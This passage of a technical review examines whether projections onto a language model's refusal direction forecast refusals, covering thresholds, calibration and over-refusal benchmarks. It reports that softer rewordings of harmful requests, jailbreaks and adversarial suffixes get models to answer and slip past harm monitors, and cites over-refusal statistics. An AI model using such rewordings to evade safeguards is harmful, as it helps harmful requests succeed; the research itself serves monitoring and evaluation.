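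These results don't settle whether the direction represents refusal or perceived harm. A model might refuse more graphic posts because it represents them as more harmful, in which case a direction that measured perceived harm would also predict refusal. The distinction matters for forecasting only if perceived harm and refusal don't coincide on other prompts. The direction does seem to help cause refusal, since removing it from the activations nearly eliminated explicit refusals of these posts.

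Goel and colleagues also measured how the projection changed when they added a clinician-developed protocol for responding to people in crisis. For the same posts, it fell by about 2 to 4 SD in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 SD in Llama-3.1-8B, measured in SDs of the projections without the protocol. On SH-Detection, the overall refusal rate fell from 20.9% to 11.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 9.5% to 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-4-mini kept a larger share of its refusals despite its larger drop in projection, so a threshold chosen under one set of instructions may fail under another.

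### Models that almost never refuse

The other four models engaged with nearly every post. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, refused 6 of the Reddit posts, or 0.4%. Predicting that it never refuses would be right 99.6% of the time, so high accuracy would not be evidence that the projection predicts refusal. AUROC avoids this problem but is very noisy here, because each of the six refusals determines a sixth of its value.

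For this reason, Goel and colleagues report an AUROC only when a model produced at least 20 refusals of the relevant kind. That rule excludes Qwen3.5-9B and MedGemma-1.5-4B entirely. Their refusal directions separated harmful from harmless instructions well, but the posts can't show whether the same directions predict refusal.

Results just above the cutoff are still sensitive to single responses. Gemma-3-27B refused 24 of the SH-Detection posts, 23 of them explicitly. The AUROC was 0.94 for explicit refusals and 0.90 for all refusals, a difference due entirely to one response.

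For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC for all refusals was 0.83 on Reddit (22 refusals) but 0.49 on SH-Detection (20 refusals). A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.72 to 0.94 and 0.36 to 0.62, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The mix of refusals doesn't explain it either, because explicit refusals were easier to predict in the other models, and they made up only 3 of the 22 refusals on Reddit, compared with 12 of the 20 on SH-Detection. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so whether it refuses may often be determined after the projection is measured, but that would not explain why the projection predicted refusals on Reddit.

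A useful test needs prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. One way to get them is to vary the wording of harmful requests.

### One request in three wordings

Karne started with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The original request served as one version, and a language model wrote the other two. In an example from the model's instructions, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbor's finances. The direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing, and the blunt version demands a foolproof plan to rob her.

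The comparison depends on the three versions asking for the same thing. Two people checked 100 sets and judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 100% of them. They also picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. This was mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect and direct wording is therefore more trustworthy than the one between direct and blunt.

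Karne's rule counts a request as answered if at least one of eight responses complies. By that rule, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect wording, 71 in their direct wording and 12 in their blunt wording. The rest form the refused group, which includes requests the model only deflected.

The table gives the mean standardized projection for each group, along with the same measure for the harmfulness direction.

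| Wording | Outcome | Requests | Refusal direction (95% interval) | Harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | +6.27 (6.08 to 6.44) | +3.06 |
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | +2.51 (2.36 to 2.66) | +1.22 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | +7.49 (7.36 to 7.60) | +3.86 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | +3.09 (2.72 to 3.46) | +1.54 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | +8.26 (8.17 to 8.34) | +4.90 |
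| Blunt | Answered | 12 | +2.89 (1.76 to 4.17) | +1.52 |

At every level of wording, refused requests had much higher projections onto the refusal direction than answered ones. The gap was 3.8 SD for indirect requests and 4.4 SD for direct ones. It was larger still for blunt requests, but only 12 of those were answered.

The intervals allow a rough estimate of the AUROC. A 95% interval for a mean extends about 1.96 × SD / √n on either side, so the projections of indirect requests must have an SD of about 1.6 in the refused group and 1.4 in the answered group. If both groups are roughly normal, then

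AUROC ≈ Φ((6.27 − 2.51) / √(1.6² + 1.4²)) ≈ 0.96

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The same calculation for the harmfulness direction gives about 0.78. For direct requests, the estimates are 0.98 for the refusal direction and 0.83 for the harmfulness direction. All of these requests are harmful, so the harm label explains none of this accuracy. The refusal direction also has a clear advantage over the harmfulness direction, although the two differ in fitting prompts and layers as well as position.

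Across different requests, the projection might predict refusal only because it tracks seriousness and the model refuses the more serious requests. Karne's design addresses this by comparing different wordings of the same request. The model refused both the blunt and direct wordings of 284 requests but answered the indirect wording. For these requests, the projection onto the refusal direction was on average 4.95 SD lower for the indirect wording than for the direct one.

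The group means suggest that softer wording does not lower the projection by that much unless the response also changes. Across all 647 requests, the average projection fell by about 2.7 SD, from 7.01 SD for direct wording to 4.29 SD for indirect wording. Subtracting the contribution of the 284 flipped requests leaves an average fall of about 1.0 SD for the other 363, most of which had the same outcome in both wordings. The fall was about five times as large in the flipped requests. For the harmfulness direction, the fall was 2.35 SD in the flipped requests and about 0.9 SD in the others, a ratio of less than three.

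The model refused 344 requests in their blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and most were still harmful after rewording. Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests, and both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%).

All the projections come from one model, which is the main limitation. Karne repeated the behavioral test on Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, but did not measure its projections. The sample also excludes 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the rewriting model refused to reword, so the results may not extend to the most sensitive subjects.

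### Why a poor harm monitor can forecast refusal well

The 284 flipped requests show why harm detection and refusal prediction need separate tests. A harm monitor should score both versions of such a request highly, because the request is harmful in either wording. A 5 SD fall in the projection from the direct version to the indirect one is therefore an error. For a refusal forecaster, the same fall is correct, because the model refuses the direct version and answers the indirect one. The more closely a score follows the model's behavior, the worse it is at detecting harmful requests that the model will answer.

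A perfect harm monitor would have the opposite weakness if it were used to predict refusals, because it would also flag the 340 indirect requests that the model answered.

Karne argues that a safety monitor is useful for flagging requests a model would answer, because flagging a request the model would refuse anyway prevents nothing. By that standard, the refusal direction is a poor monitor. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it flags 94% of the refused indirect requests but only 27% of the answered ones. The same figures are encouraging for a developer who wants to predict refusals without generating responses.

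Arditi and colleagues found that in a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B, an adversarial suffix that suppressed refusal of harmful requests also lowered the activations' projection onto the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests.

The harmful requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT answered still averaged 2.5 to 3.1 SD above ordinary prompts, so the projection is not a pure measure of refusal. The direction may retain some information about harm, or the model may have been close to refusing these requests, since it may have refused some of them seven times out of eight. The group averages can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a threshold based on ordinary prompts will predict too many refusals among harmful requests if the goal is to find the ones the model never answers.

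### Single directions and trained probes

A difference of means is simple to compute but is not usually the best linear predictor. It gives weight to every coordinate in which the class averages differ, even one that varies too much within each class to be very informative about an individual prompt. A trained probe can learn to give such coordinates less weight.

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, one mostly reflecting topic and the other mostly reflecting the coming response. Refused prompts average 3 higher than answered ones on the topic coordinate and 1 higher on the response coordinate. Within each class, the SDs are 3 and 0.5. The difference of means is (3, 1), which points mainly along the topic coordinate, and projecting onto it gives an AUROC of 0.78 if the activations are normally distributed. The best direction in this case is

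w = Σ⁻¹(mean of refused − mean of answered)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Here that means dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance, which gives (3/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.33, 4). The AUROC rises to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.39, even though both come from the same data.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in real activations. It compared responses in which a model declined to answer with responses in which it answered wrongly, so the refusals it studied were not refusals of harmful requests. The difference of means and the direction of a trained probe had a cosine similarity of 0.46. The difference of means also reflected the topic of the question and how current it was. About 96% of its length lay in the plane of the two directions along which activations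 varied most, compared with 47% for the probe. The probe's direction was close to the one given by the formula above.

These results suggest that probes trained on refused and answered prompts should predict refusal better than the usual refusal direction, if there are enough examples. *EmoRSS* takes its direction from such a probe, at the layer where refusal and compliance are easiest to tell apart. However, training a probe requires generating and labeling responses first, and a probe with thousands of weights can overfit a small sample.

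Karne trained a linear probe to recognize harmful prompts from activations just before generation, the same position used for the refusal direction. Among indirect requests, the probe flagged refused ones 3.8 times as often as answered ones. Its scores were therefore related to refusal, but this was a side effect of training it to detect harm, and it was not optimized to predict refusal.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports the weakest result for a single direction. It tested a jailbreak under which a model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered 29. The difference of means between the refused and answered prompts had a cross-validated AUROC of only 0.65, compared with 0.64 for a harm direction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular (absolute cosine similarity 0.06). The paper concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several dimensions, which a single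 projection would capture poorly.

This result is hard to reconcile with the much larger separation in Gemma-4-31B-IT. The setting may explain part of the difference. The jailbreak fixed the opening of the response, so the activations came from after the end of the prompt. It was also tuned to keep the model near the boundary between refusing and answering, where prompts should be harder to rank than a mixture of clear refusals and clear answers. The sample is small too. With 41 refused and 29 answered prompts, an AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.78.

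Recognizing refusal is easier after the model has started writing. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, averaged activations over the first eight tokens of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's responses to harmful prompts with attack suffixes. A detector based on distances to earlier examples separated 14 compliant responses from 226 refusals with an AUROC of 0.960. At the chosen threshold, though, its accuracy was 88.3%, while labeling every response a refusal would give 94.2%. The reported accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 compliant responses but also flagged 27 refusals. Most of its warnings were therefore wrong despite the high AUROC, which can happen when one outcome is rare.

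Xu calls prediction from the prompt alone "still a difficult but promising direction", arguing that the model has not committed to a response before generation begins. The estimated AUROC of 0.96 for indirect requests in Gemma-4-31B-IT suggests that the outcome is already largely predictable by then, at least in that model.

### How label errors affect the results

Errors in the refusal labels can make a good forecast look worse than it is. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels on 50 responses to harmful instructions. Searching for stock phrases identified only 36% of the refusals, though it never labeled a compliant response as a refusal. A safety model from the Llama Guard family identified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant responses.

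The reported accuracies imply that there were 25 refusals and 25 compliant responses. Suppose a projection ranked every refusal above every compliant response, and that the labeling errors were unrelated to the projection within each group. Its AUROC would be 1.0 against the human labels. It would be about 0.86 against the safety model's labels, because the safety model mislabeled 4 refusals as compliant and 3 compliant responses as refusals, and about 0.80 against the phrase search's labels.

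An AUROC of 0.85 for refusal could therefore come from a mediocre forecast scored against accurate labels or a very good forecast scored against poor ones. The adjustment doesn't apply directly to the results on suicidal disclosures, because Goel and colleagues used a different judge and a more detailed set of categories. In Karne's data, the human annotators counted many of the responses that the judge labeled as deflections as compliance, so the refused group probably includes some requests that the model answered. If those requests have low projections, the true gap between refused and answered requests is wider than the table shows.

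## Where to set the threshold

A developer needs a threshold to turn the ranking that AUROC measures into a forecast for each prompt. The developer can set it from the scores of ordinary traffic, at the midpoint between two class means, or from a sample of labeled responses. With labeled responses, the developer can either choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy or fit a curve that gives a probability of refusal. Karne didn't evaluate the projection as a refusal forecast, but the published figures for Gemma-4-31B-IT are detailed enough to estimate how each method would perform.

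### A percentile of ordinary traffic

The percentile method needs neither harm labels nor responses. A developer scores a large sample of ordinary prompts, decides what share of them to flag, and reads off the threshold. Karne's threshold of 3.44 SD, the 99th percentile of the WildChat prompts, flagged 94% of the refused indirect requests and 27% of the answered ones. Those shares imply roughly these counts:

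| | Forecast: refusal | Forecast: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (307) | 289 | 18 |
| Answered (340) | 92 | 248 |

The forecast would be right for 537 of the 647 requests, an accuracy of 83%. Of the 381 refusals it would forecast, 289 would be real, a precision of 76%. Always forecasting an answer would be right 53% of the time. The threshold came from ordinary prompts, so these requests played no part in setting it.

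Most of the errors are false alarms, as we would expect when a threshold based only on ordinary prompts is applied to harmful ones.

### Class means and best accuracy

With labeled responses, we can look for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. With the normal approximation and the SDs from the earlier AUROC estimate (1.61 for refused indirect requests and 1.41 for answered ones), the accuracy at a threshold t is

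accuracy(t) = [307 × Φ((6.27 − t) / 1.61) + 340 × Φ((t − 2.51) / 1.41)] / 647

Accuracy is highest near t = 4.4, at about 89%, with precision about 90% and recall about 88%. These estimates are probably slightly high, because at t = 3.44 the same formula gives an accuracy of 85%, while the published shares give 83%.

The midpoint between the refused and answered means is also 4.4, because the two groups are similar in size and spread. A developer without labeled responses could use the midpoint between ordinary and harmful prompts, but the result would depend on the wording of the harmful prompts. The table compares these choices on the indirect requests.

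| Method | Threshold (SD) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of ordinary and indirect harmful prompts | 2.1 | 68% |
| 99th percentile of ordinary prompts | 3.4 | 83% |
| Midpoint of ordinary and direct harmful prompts | 3.5 | 85% |
| Midpoint of ordinary and blunt harmful prompts | 4.1 | 89% |
| Midpoint of refused and answered indirect requests | 4.4 | 89% |
| Best accuracy on indirect requests | 4.4 | 89% |

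Blunt prompts do well here only because they happen to put the midpoint close to the model's own boundary.

The midpoint between refused and answered prompts works less well when one outcome is much more common. The model refused 576 of the directly worded requests and answered 71. By the same normal approximation, the midpoint for those requests is 5.3 and gives 93% accuracy, while the best threshold is about 4.2 and gives 96%. Always predicting refusal would give 89%. The threshold of 4.4 from the indirect requests would also give about 96%, so one threshold seems to work for both wordings in this model.

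### A fitted probability

A single threshold treats a prompt just above it the same as one far above it. Logistic regression instead fits a curve that turns the standardized projection z into a probability:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

The slope b sets how quickly the probability rises, and the curve crosses 50% at z = −a/b. If z is normally distributed with the same SD for refused and answered prompts, b equals the difference between the two means divided by the square of that SD. For the indirect requests, a pooled SD of about 1.51 gives a slope of about 1.65 and a 50% point near 4.45. The estimated probability of refusal is 8% at 3 SD, about 16% at the percentile threshold of 3.44 SD, and 93% at 6 SD.

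Because "refused" here means that none of eight responses complied, the chance that a single response is a refusal would be higher at every projection. A developer interested in single responses should fit the curve to those instead.

A probability also lets the developer take the costs of errors into account. The cheapest policy is to forecast refusal whenever

P(refusal) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed refusal)

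If a missed refusal is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a refusal probability of 0.2, which corresponds to a projection of about 3.6 SD on the estimated curve. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is a probability of 0.5.

Curves fitted to one model probably won't suit another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) provides evidence for this from tests on 15 chat models. Its main score comes from Latent Guard, a harm monitor introduced in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The score is a prompt's cosine similarity to the average harmful activation minus its similarity to the average harmless one, averaged over all layers. Latent Guard normally reads the last token of the request. When Mishra and colleagues moved it to the prompt-final position, it detected harmful prompts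 almost exactly as well as a projection onto the refusal direction.

At that position, the score ranked refused harmful prompts above answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.90. With the harm label held fixed, a one-SD increase in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by about 13 in the median model, and by about 2 to 88 across models. The same increase can therefore raise the chance of refusal slightly in one model and make refusal nearly certain in another.

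### Strict thresholds

At a strict threshold, small differences in AUROC can correspond to large differences in detection. Llorente-Saguer reports the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. The request-token direction detected 80% of harmful prompts when an optimizer had adjusted it (mean AUROC 0.982) and 71% as a plain difference of means (mean AUROC 0.975).

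Part of that gap is a matter of arithmetic. If both classes are normal with the same SD, and their means are d SDs apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

detection at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

When AUROC is close to 1, a small increase in it requires a large increase in d, which raises the detection rate considerably. The table compares the calculated detection rates with the measured ones.

| Score | AUROC | Detection if normal | Measured detection |
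|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized direction, prompt-final position | 0.993 | 87% | 91% |
| Optimized direction, request tokens | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Difference of means, request tokens | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |
| Gemma-3 base model's direction, used on its chat model | 0.922 | 37% | 18% |

The last two scores do much worse than you would expect from their AUROCs. A small group of harmless prompts with very high scores could cause this, because such prompts raise the threshold but barely affect AUROC. ShieldGemma did worst against XSTest, whose prompts are worded to look harmful. The Gemma-3 chat model's own direction detected 75%. Using the base model's direction instead lowered detection by 57 percentage points but lowered AUROC by less than 0.06.

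These rates have a large margin of error, because 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts. Llorente-Saguer also set the threshold on the evaluation data, so the rates show the best performance available at that false-positive rate, not the performance of a threshold fixed in advance. All of the rates measure how well harmful prompts are detected, not how well refusals are predicted.

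For refusal, the choice of negative class matters even more. If we wanted a 1% false-positive rate on answered indirect requests instead of on ordinary prompts, we would have to raise the threshold to about 5.8 SD under the normal approximation, and the share of refused requests above it would fall from 94% to about 62%.

### When refusals are rare

The harmful requests in the wording study were almost evenly split between refused and answered, but in most real traffic refusals are much rarer. If a share π of prompts is refused, the forecast catches a share h of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the answered prompts, then

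precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the model refuses 2% of prompts, and the forecast catches 94% of those refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the answered prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, it correctly flags 188 and wrongly flags 98, so its precision is 66%. The table shows how precision changes with the refusal rate when the other two rates stay fixed.

| Share of prompts refused | Precision |
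|---|---|
| 0.4% | 27% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 21% | 96% |

Refusal rates can differ this much between models given the same prompts. On the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts that Goel and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.4% and Phi-4-mini about 21%. GPT-4o-mini, which they could test only through its responses, refused 3.3% to 7.0% across the three datasets. If a threshold had the same hit rate and false-positive rate in both Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, its warnings would be mostly correct for Phi-4-mini and mostly false for Qwen3.5-9B.

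Precision is 66% if the answered prompts are all ordinary. If another 2% of traffic consisted of indirect harmful requests that the model answers, the forecast would flag 27% of them, and precision would fall to 56%. A higher threshold would increase precision. For example, if it lowered the hit rate to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%, precision with only ordinary answered prompts would rise from 66% to 89%.

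A fitted curve also depends on the refusal rate in the data used to fit it. Logistic regression on a sample split evenly between refusals and answers will give probabilities that are too high for traffic with few refusals. If the projections within each class have the same distribution in the sample and the traffic, you can correct the curve by subtracting a constant from a. But the answered prompts will usually differ too, so refitting on a sample of the actual traffic is safer.

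### New sources of traffic

A threshold set on one sample of ordinary prompts can miss its target on new ones for two reasons. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, or the new prompts may come from a different population. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound on the first kind of error. If m independent safe prompts set a threshold with a target false-positive rate q, then with probability at least 1 − δ

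true false-positive rate ≤ q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

With a 1% target and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.4% for 10,000 prompts and 5.3% for 1,000. This bound is loose because it holds for every percentile at once. An ordinary binomial calculation for 10,000 prompts gives a likely error of about 0.2 percentage points.

Changing the population can have a larger effect. The false-positive rates of Karne's monitors rose from 1% on WildChat to between 2.0% and 3.6% on LMSYS, more than chance can explain. The two samples had passed the same filters but differed in other ways, such as the share of English prompts, which was 79% in LMSYS and 46% in WildChat. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

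Those figures are for seven harm monitors. Karne didn't repeat the test with the refusal projection, so we don't know how far its threshold would move. If the projection's false-positive rate rose by the same amount, precision in the example with 2% refusals would fall from 66% to between 35% and 49%.

Stricter thresholds also miss more. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the linear probe missed 270 before recalibration on LMSYS and 326 after. Latent Guard's misses rose from 261 to 283. It is the closest of the seven to the refusal projection because both are built from class means, so this is weak evidence that scores based on class means move less than those of trained probes.

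Unusual prompts can cause much larger errors. Mishra and colleagues took ordinary instructions, changed one or two words to make them sound violent or criminal, and set the threshold of each trained harm probe so that it flagged the same number of these harmless prompts as the model refused. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 59% to 84% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the models refused about 4% of them.

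*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) found that better-calibrated probability estimates did not keep the false-positive rate at its target. Even within the same benchmark, thresholds set for a 5% rate on training data gave about 6% on test data.

### Published thresholds

No published study seems to have chosen a threshold on the refusal projection using one set of labeled responses and tested it on another. The closest studies use related scores or set the threshold differently.

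*ALTSTEER* steers the model's response whenever a prompt's score is above a threshold of zero. The score is the prompt's cosine similarity to the method's own refusal direction, averaged over layers. The table gives the method's accuracy at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 74.4% | 44.1% |
| 0 | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| +0.1 | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| +0.2 | 81.4% | 61.0% |

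A threshold of zero, which nobody had tuned, was the best of the tested values in both models. But the paper doesn't specify whether it counted a prompt as positive because it was harmful or because the model refused it. The Qwen2.5 figures imply that 39.4% of the prompts were positive, which matches the share of harmful prompts in a pool of the paper's four harmful test sets, XSTest, MATH500 and the standard GSM8K test set. The accuracies therefore almost certainly measure harm detection.

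Zero is also a less principled threshold than it looks. A cosine of zero means only that the activation is perpendicular to the refusal direction, and any component shared by all activations can shift every prompt's score up or down. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores lie so close together that raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 lowers recall from 81% to 1%. A small shift in another model or setting could therefore make the forecast much less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the mild change of placing a harmless exchange before each harmful request lowered the share of requests above zero only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

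Latent Guard also sets its threshold at zero, which worked badly on new data. Mishra and colleagues applied this threshold at the last token of the request to harmful and harmless prompts with the same jailbreak-style wrapping. They added the share of harmful prompts it missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged. The sum was 0.78 to 0.96 in all 15 models, compared with 1.0 for random guessing. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the two classes' scores overlapped heavily.

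The same researchers got much better results for refusal at the prompt-final position. They set each model's threshold so that the score flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. Across models, the score then flagged a median of 94% of the harmful prompts they refused and 18% of those they answered. The models refused about 32% of the harmful prompts, so these medians imply an accuracy of about 86% in predicting refusal on harmful prompts, compared with 68% for always predicting an answer, and a precision of about 71%.

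The true precision may be higher, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. An audit of the responses counted as answers to 135 harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals the search missed, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct predictions.

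## Borderline prompts and over-refusal

A prompt can be borderline in three ways. It can be harmless but look harmful, it can have a projection close to the threshold, or it can get a refusal on some samples and an answer on others. These don't necessarily go together. For example, a model might reliably answer a request that sounds alarming, or sometimes refuse one that contains no alarming words.

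### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers often take harmless prompts that look harmful from two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill the lights in a room. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 synthetic prompts, including one about how to construct a fictional narrative that may resemble a deception. It also has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts and a control set of 600 toxic ones. Researchers can use the toxic prompts to detect models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

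*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easier for the strongest models. This is good for users, but it leaves fewer refusals for testing predictions of refusal.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted OR-Bench prompts by their activations in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The general prompts, which models rarely refuse, lay near ordinary harmless prompts, while the hard subset lay closer to harmful ones. This could be because activations reflect whether the model is about to refuse, or because the hard prompts are worded more alarmingly. The plot also shows the directions along which activations vary most, which may not include the refusal direction.

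### Refused and answered harmless prompts

A fair test of whether the projection predicts over-refusal would compare harmless prompts the model refuses with equally alarming-sounding harmless prompts it answers. If the answered prompts were everyday instructions, the projection could separate the two groups even if it tracked only alarming wording.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides partial evidence from Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. At the last token of the whole prompt, harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused were on average more similar to refused harmful prompts than to answered harmless ones. This pattern began in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. At the last token of the request, the same prompts were closer to the answered harmless group.

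Alarming words alone don't easily explain that reversal, because the request is the same at both positions. But the answered harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so the comparison doesn't show whether answered XSTest prompts would also have fallen on the refused side. The comparison also uses cosine similarity to two averages instead of a projection.

Other studies measure angles between directions, which tell us something about the projection. If m_R and m_A are the mean activations of refused and answered harmless prompts, the gap between their mean projections is

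(m_R − m_A) · r̂ = ‖m_R − m_A‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the refusal direction and the line joining the two means. A cosine of 0.1 means that the refusal direction captures a tenth of the distance between the groups.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured such cosines in Gemma-2-9B at the second-to-last token of the prompt. Their refusal direction is the mean activation on refused harmful prompts minus the mean on answered harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* used the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as translating sensitive text or analyzing its sentiment.

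| Model | Groups compared | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Refused and answered harmful prompts | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refused and answered harmless prompts | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refused XSTest prompts and randomly sampled answered harmless prompts | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused and answered harmless tasks | 0.41 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal direction captures much more of the difference between refused and answered prompts when the prompts are harmful than when they are harmless. Averaging over repeated samples raised the figure for harmless prompts only to 0.12, so small samples don't explain why it is low. All else being equal, we would expect the projection to predict refusal of harmful requests better than it predicts over-refusal.

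The XSTest result complicates this. Joad and colleagues treat it as further evidence that refusals of harmless prompts have their own direction, since the XSTest direction had a cosine of only 0.15 with the direction from their larger pool of refused harmless prompts. But its cosine with the ordinary refusal direction was 0.53, which is a substantial overlap. This could mean that the projection reflects refusal on prompts like these, or that it reflects alarming wording, if the randomly sampled answered prompts were worded more plainly. The estimate is also uncertain because it uses only 23 refused XSTest prompts.

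Angles alone don't determine accuracy, because they leave out the spread of projections within each group.

The type of task can also affect accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations in the middle layers clustered mainly by task, and refused harmless prompts lay inside their task's cluster. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are and has a maximum of 1, reached 0.45 for tasks but only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task. If tasks also differ along the refusal direction, a single threshold could predict refusal for many translation requests and few sentiment requests, regardless of which ones the model refused. A developer could check this by comparing refused and answered prompts within each task.

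Apart from the work on suicidal disclosures, no published study seems to report how well the usual refusal direction ranks harmless prompts that the model refuses above those it answers. The closest result comes from a trained probe in a study of emotional wording.

### Emotional wording

*EmoRSS* tests whether expressing distress makes models refuse requests they would otherwise answer. It used 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from four benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench, with a short first-person statement before each one. Each request appeared once with a calm statement and once with a distressed one. Raters scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale.

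In one case, Llama-3.1-8B answered an OR-Bench request about a deceptive narrative when the user claimed to feel calm, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user claimed to feel deeply distressed.

The refusal direction in this study comes from a logistic regression probe trained on refused and answered requests, not from a difference of means. On requests with calm statements, the probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 in Qwen3-8B at the last position of the prompt.

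Harm detection could account for much of that, because half the requests were harmful. We can estimate how much from the refusal rates on the other half of the data. With calm statements, Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the roughly 128 harmful requests in that half and about 22 of the 128 harmless ones. If the probe's data had the same mix, a score that detected only harm would have an AUROC of 0.93.

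An AUROC of 0.998 means that at most about 40 of the 15,900 pairs were ranked wrongly. Even if both prompts in all of those pairs were harmless, the AUROC for refused against answered harmless requests would be about 0.98. The same calculation gives at least 0.82 for Qwen3-8B. These estimates may be slightly high because the researchers chose the layer with the best AUROC. Still, they suggest that activations at the end of the prompt contain enough information to predict over-refusal well, at least with a direction trained on refusals.

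Distress moved harmless requests toward refusal on this direction in both models, but there was no consistent shift for harmful requests. The paper shows the size of the shift in a chart and gives no figure in the text. Its unit is the SD of projections over calm requests, harmful and harmless together, which is larger than the SD within either group. For two equally large groups with the same SD s and means D apart, the combined SD is

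√(s² + D²/4)

If the means are 6 within-group SDs apart, one unit equals about 3.2 within-group SDs. A shift that looks small in this unit could therefore be large compared with the differences among harmless requests. The shift also can't be compared directly with Karne's figures, which use the SD of ordinary prompts.

The paper reports that distress multiplied the ratio of refusal-token to compliance-token probability at the first output token by an average of about 2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 25 in Qwen3-8B. The reported refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3-8B.

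The rates with distressed statements are averages over three benchmarks that give each benchmark equal weight. The published percentages imply these counts of refused requests:

| Source of harmless requests | Requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 64 | 9 | 10 |
| JailbreakBench | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| XSTest | 32 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 128 | 25 | 27 |

If the refusal rates for calm requests are simple percentages of the 128 requests, refusals rose by only three in Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 on calm requests to 25 on distressed ones, and from 8 to 27 in Qwen3-8B. Some of the refusal labels are also doubtful, because a separate annotation of Qwen3-8B's responses to 128 distressed harmless requests found only 18 that failed to answer, compared with the 27 counted as refusals.

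We still don't know whether the shift predicts which requests the model will refuse, because the paper reports only averages. Both models still answered about 80% of the distressed requests, so a shift toward refusal often did not lead to a refusal. A direct test would compare the shift in requests that went from answered to refused with the shift in those that stayed answered. It should also account for the starting projection, since a request already near the threshold needs a smaller shift to be refused.

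### Alarming prompts as the contrast set

If the harmless class consists of alarming prompts instead of everyday ones, much of the difference in wording between the two classes should disappear.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation measures alarming wording and another measures harm. Everyday prompts average (0, 0), harmless prompts with alarming wording average (3, 0), and harmful prompts average (3, 3). The table shows each group's mean projection onto three possible directions.

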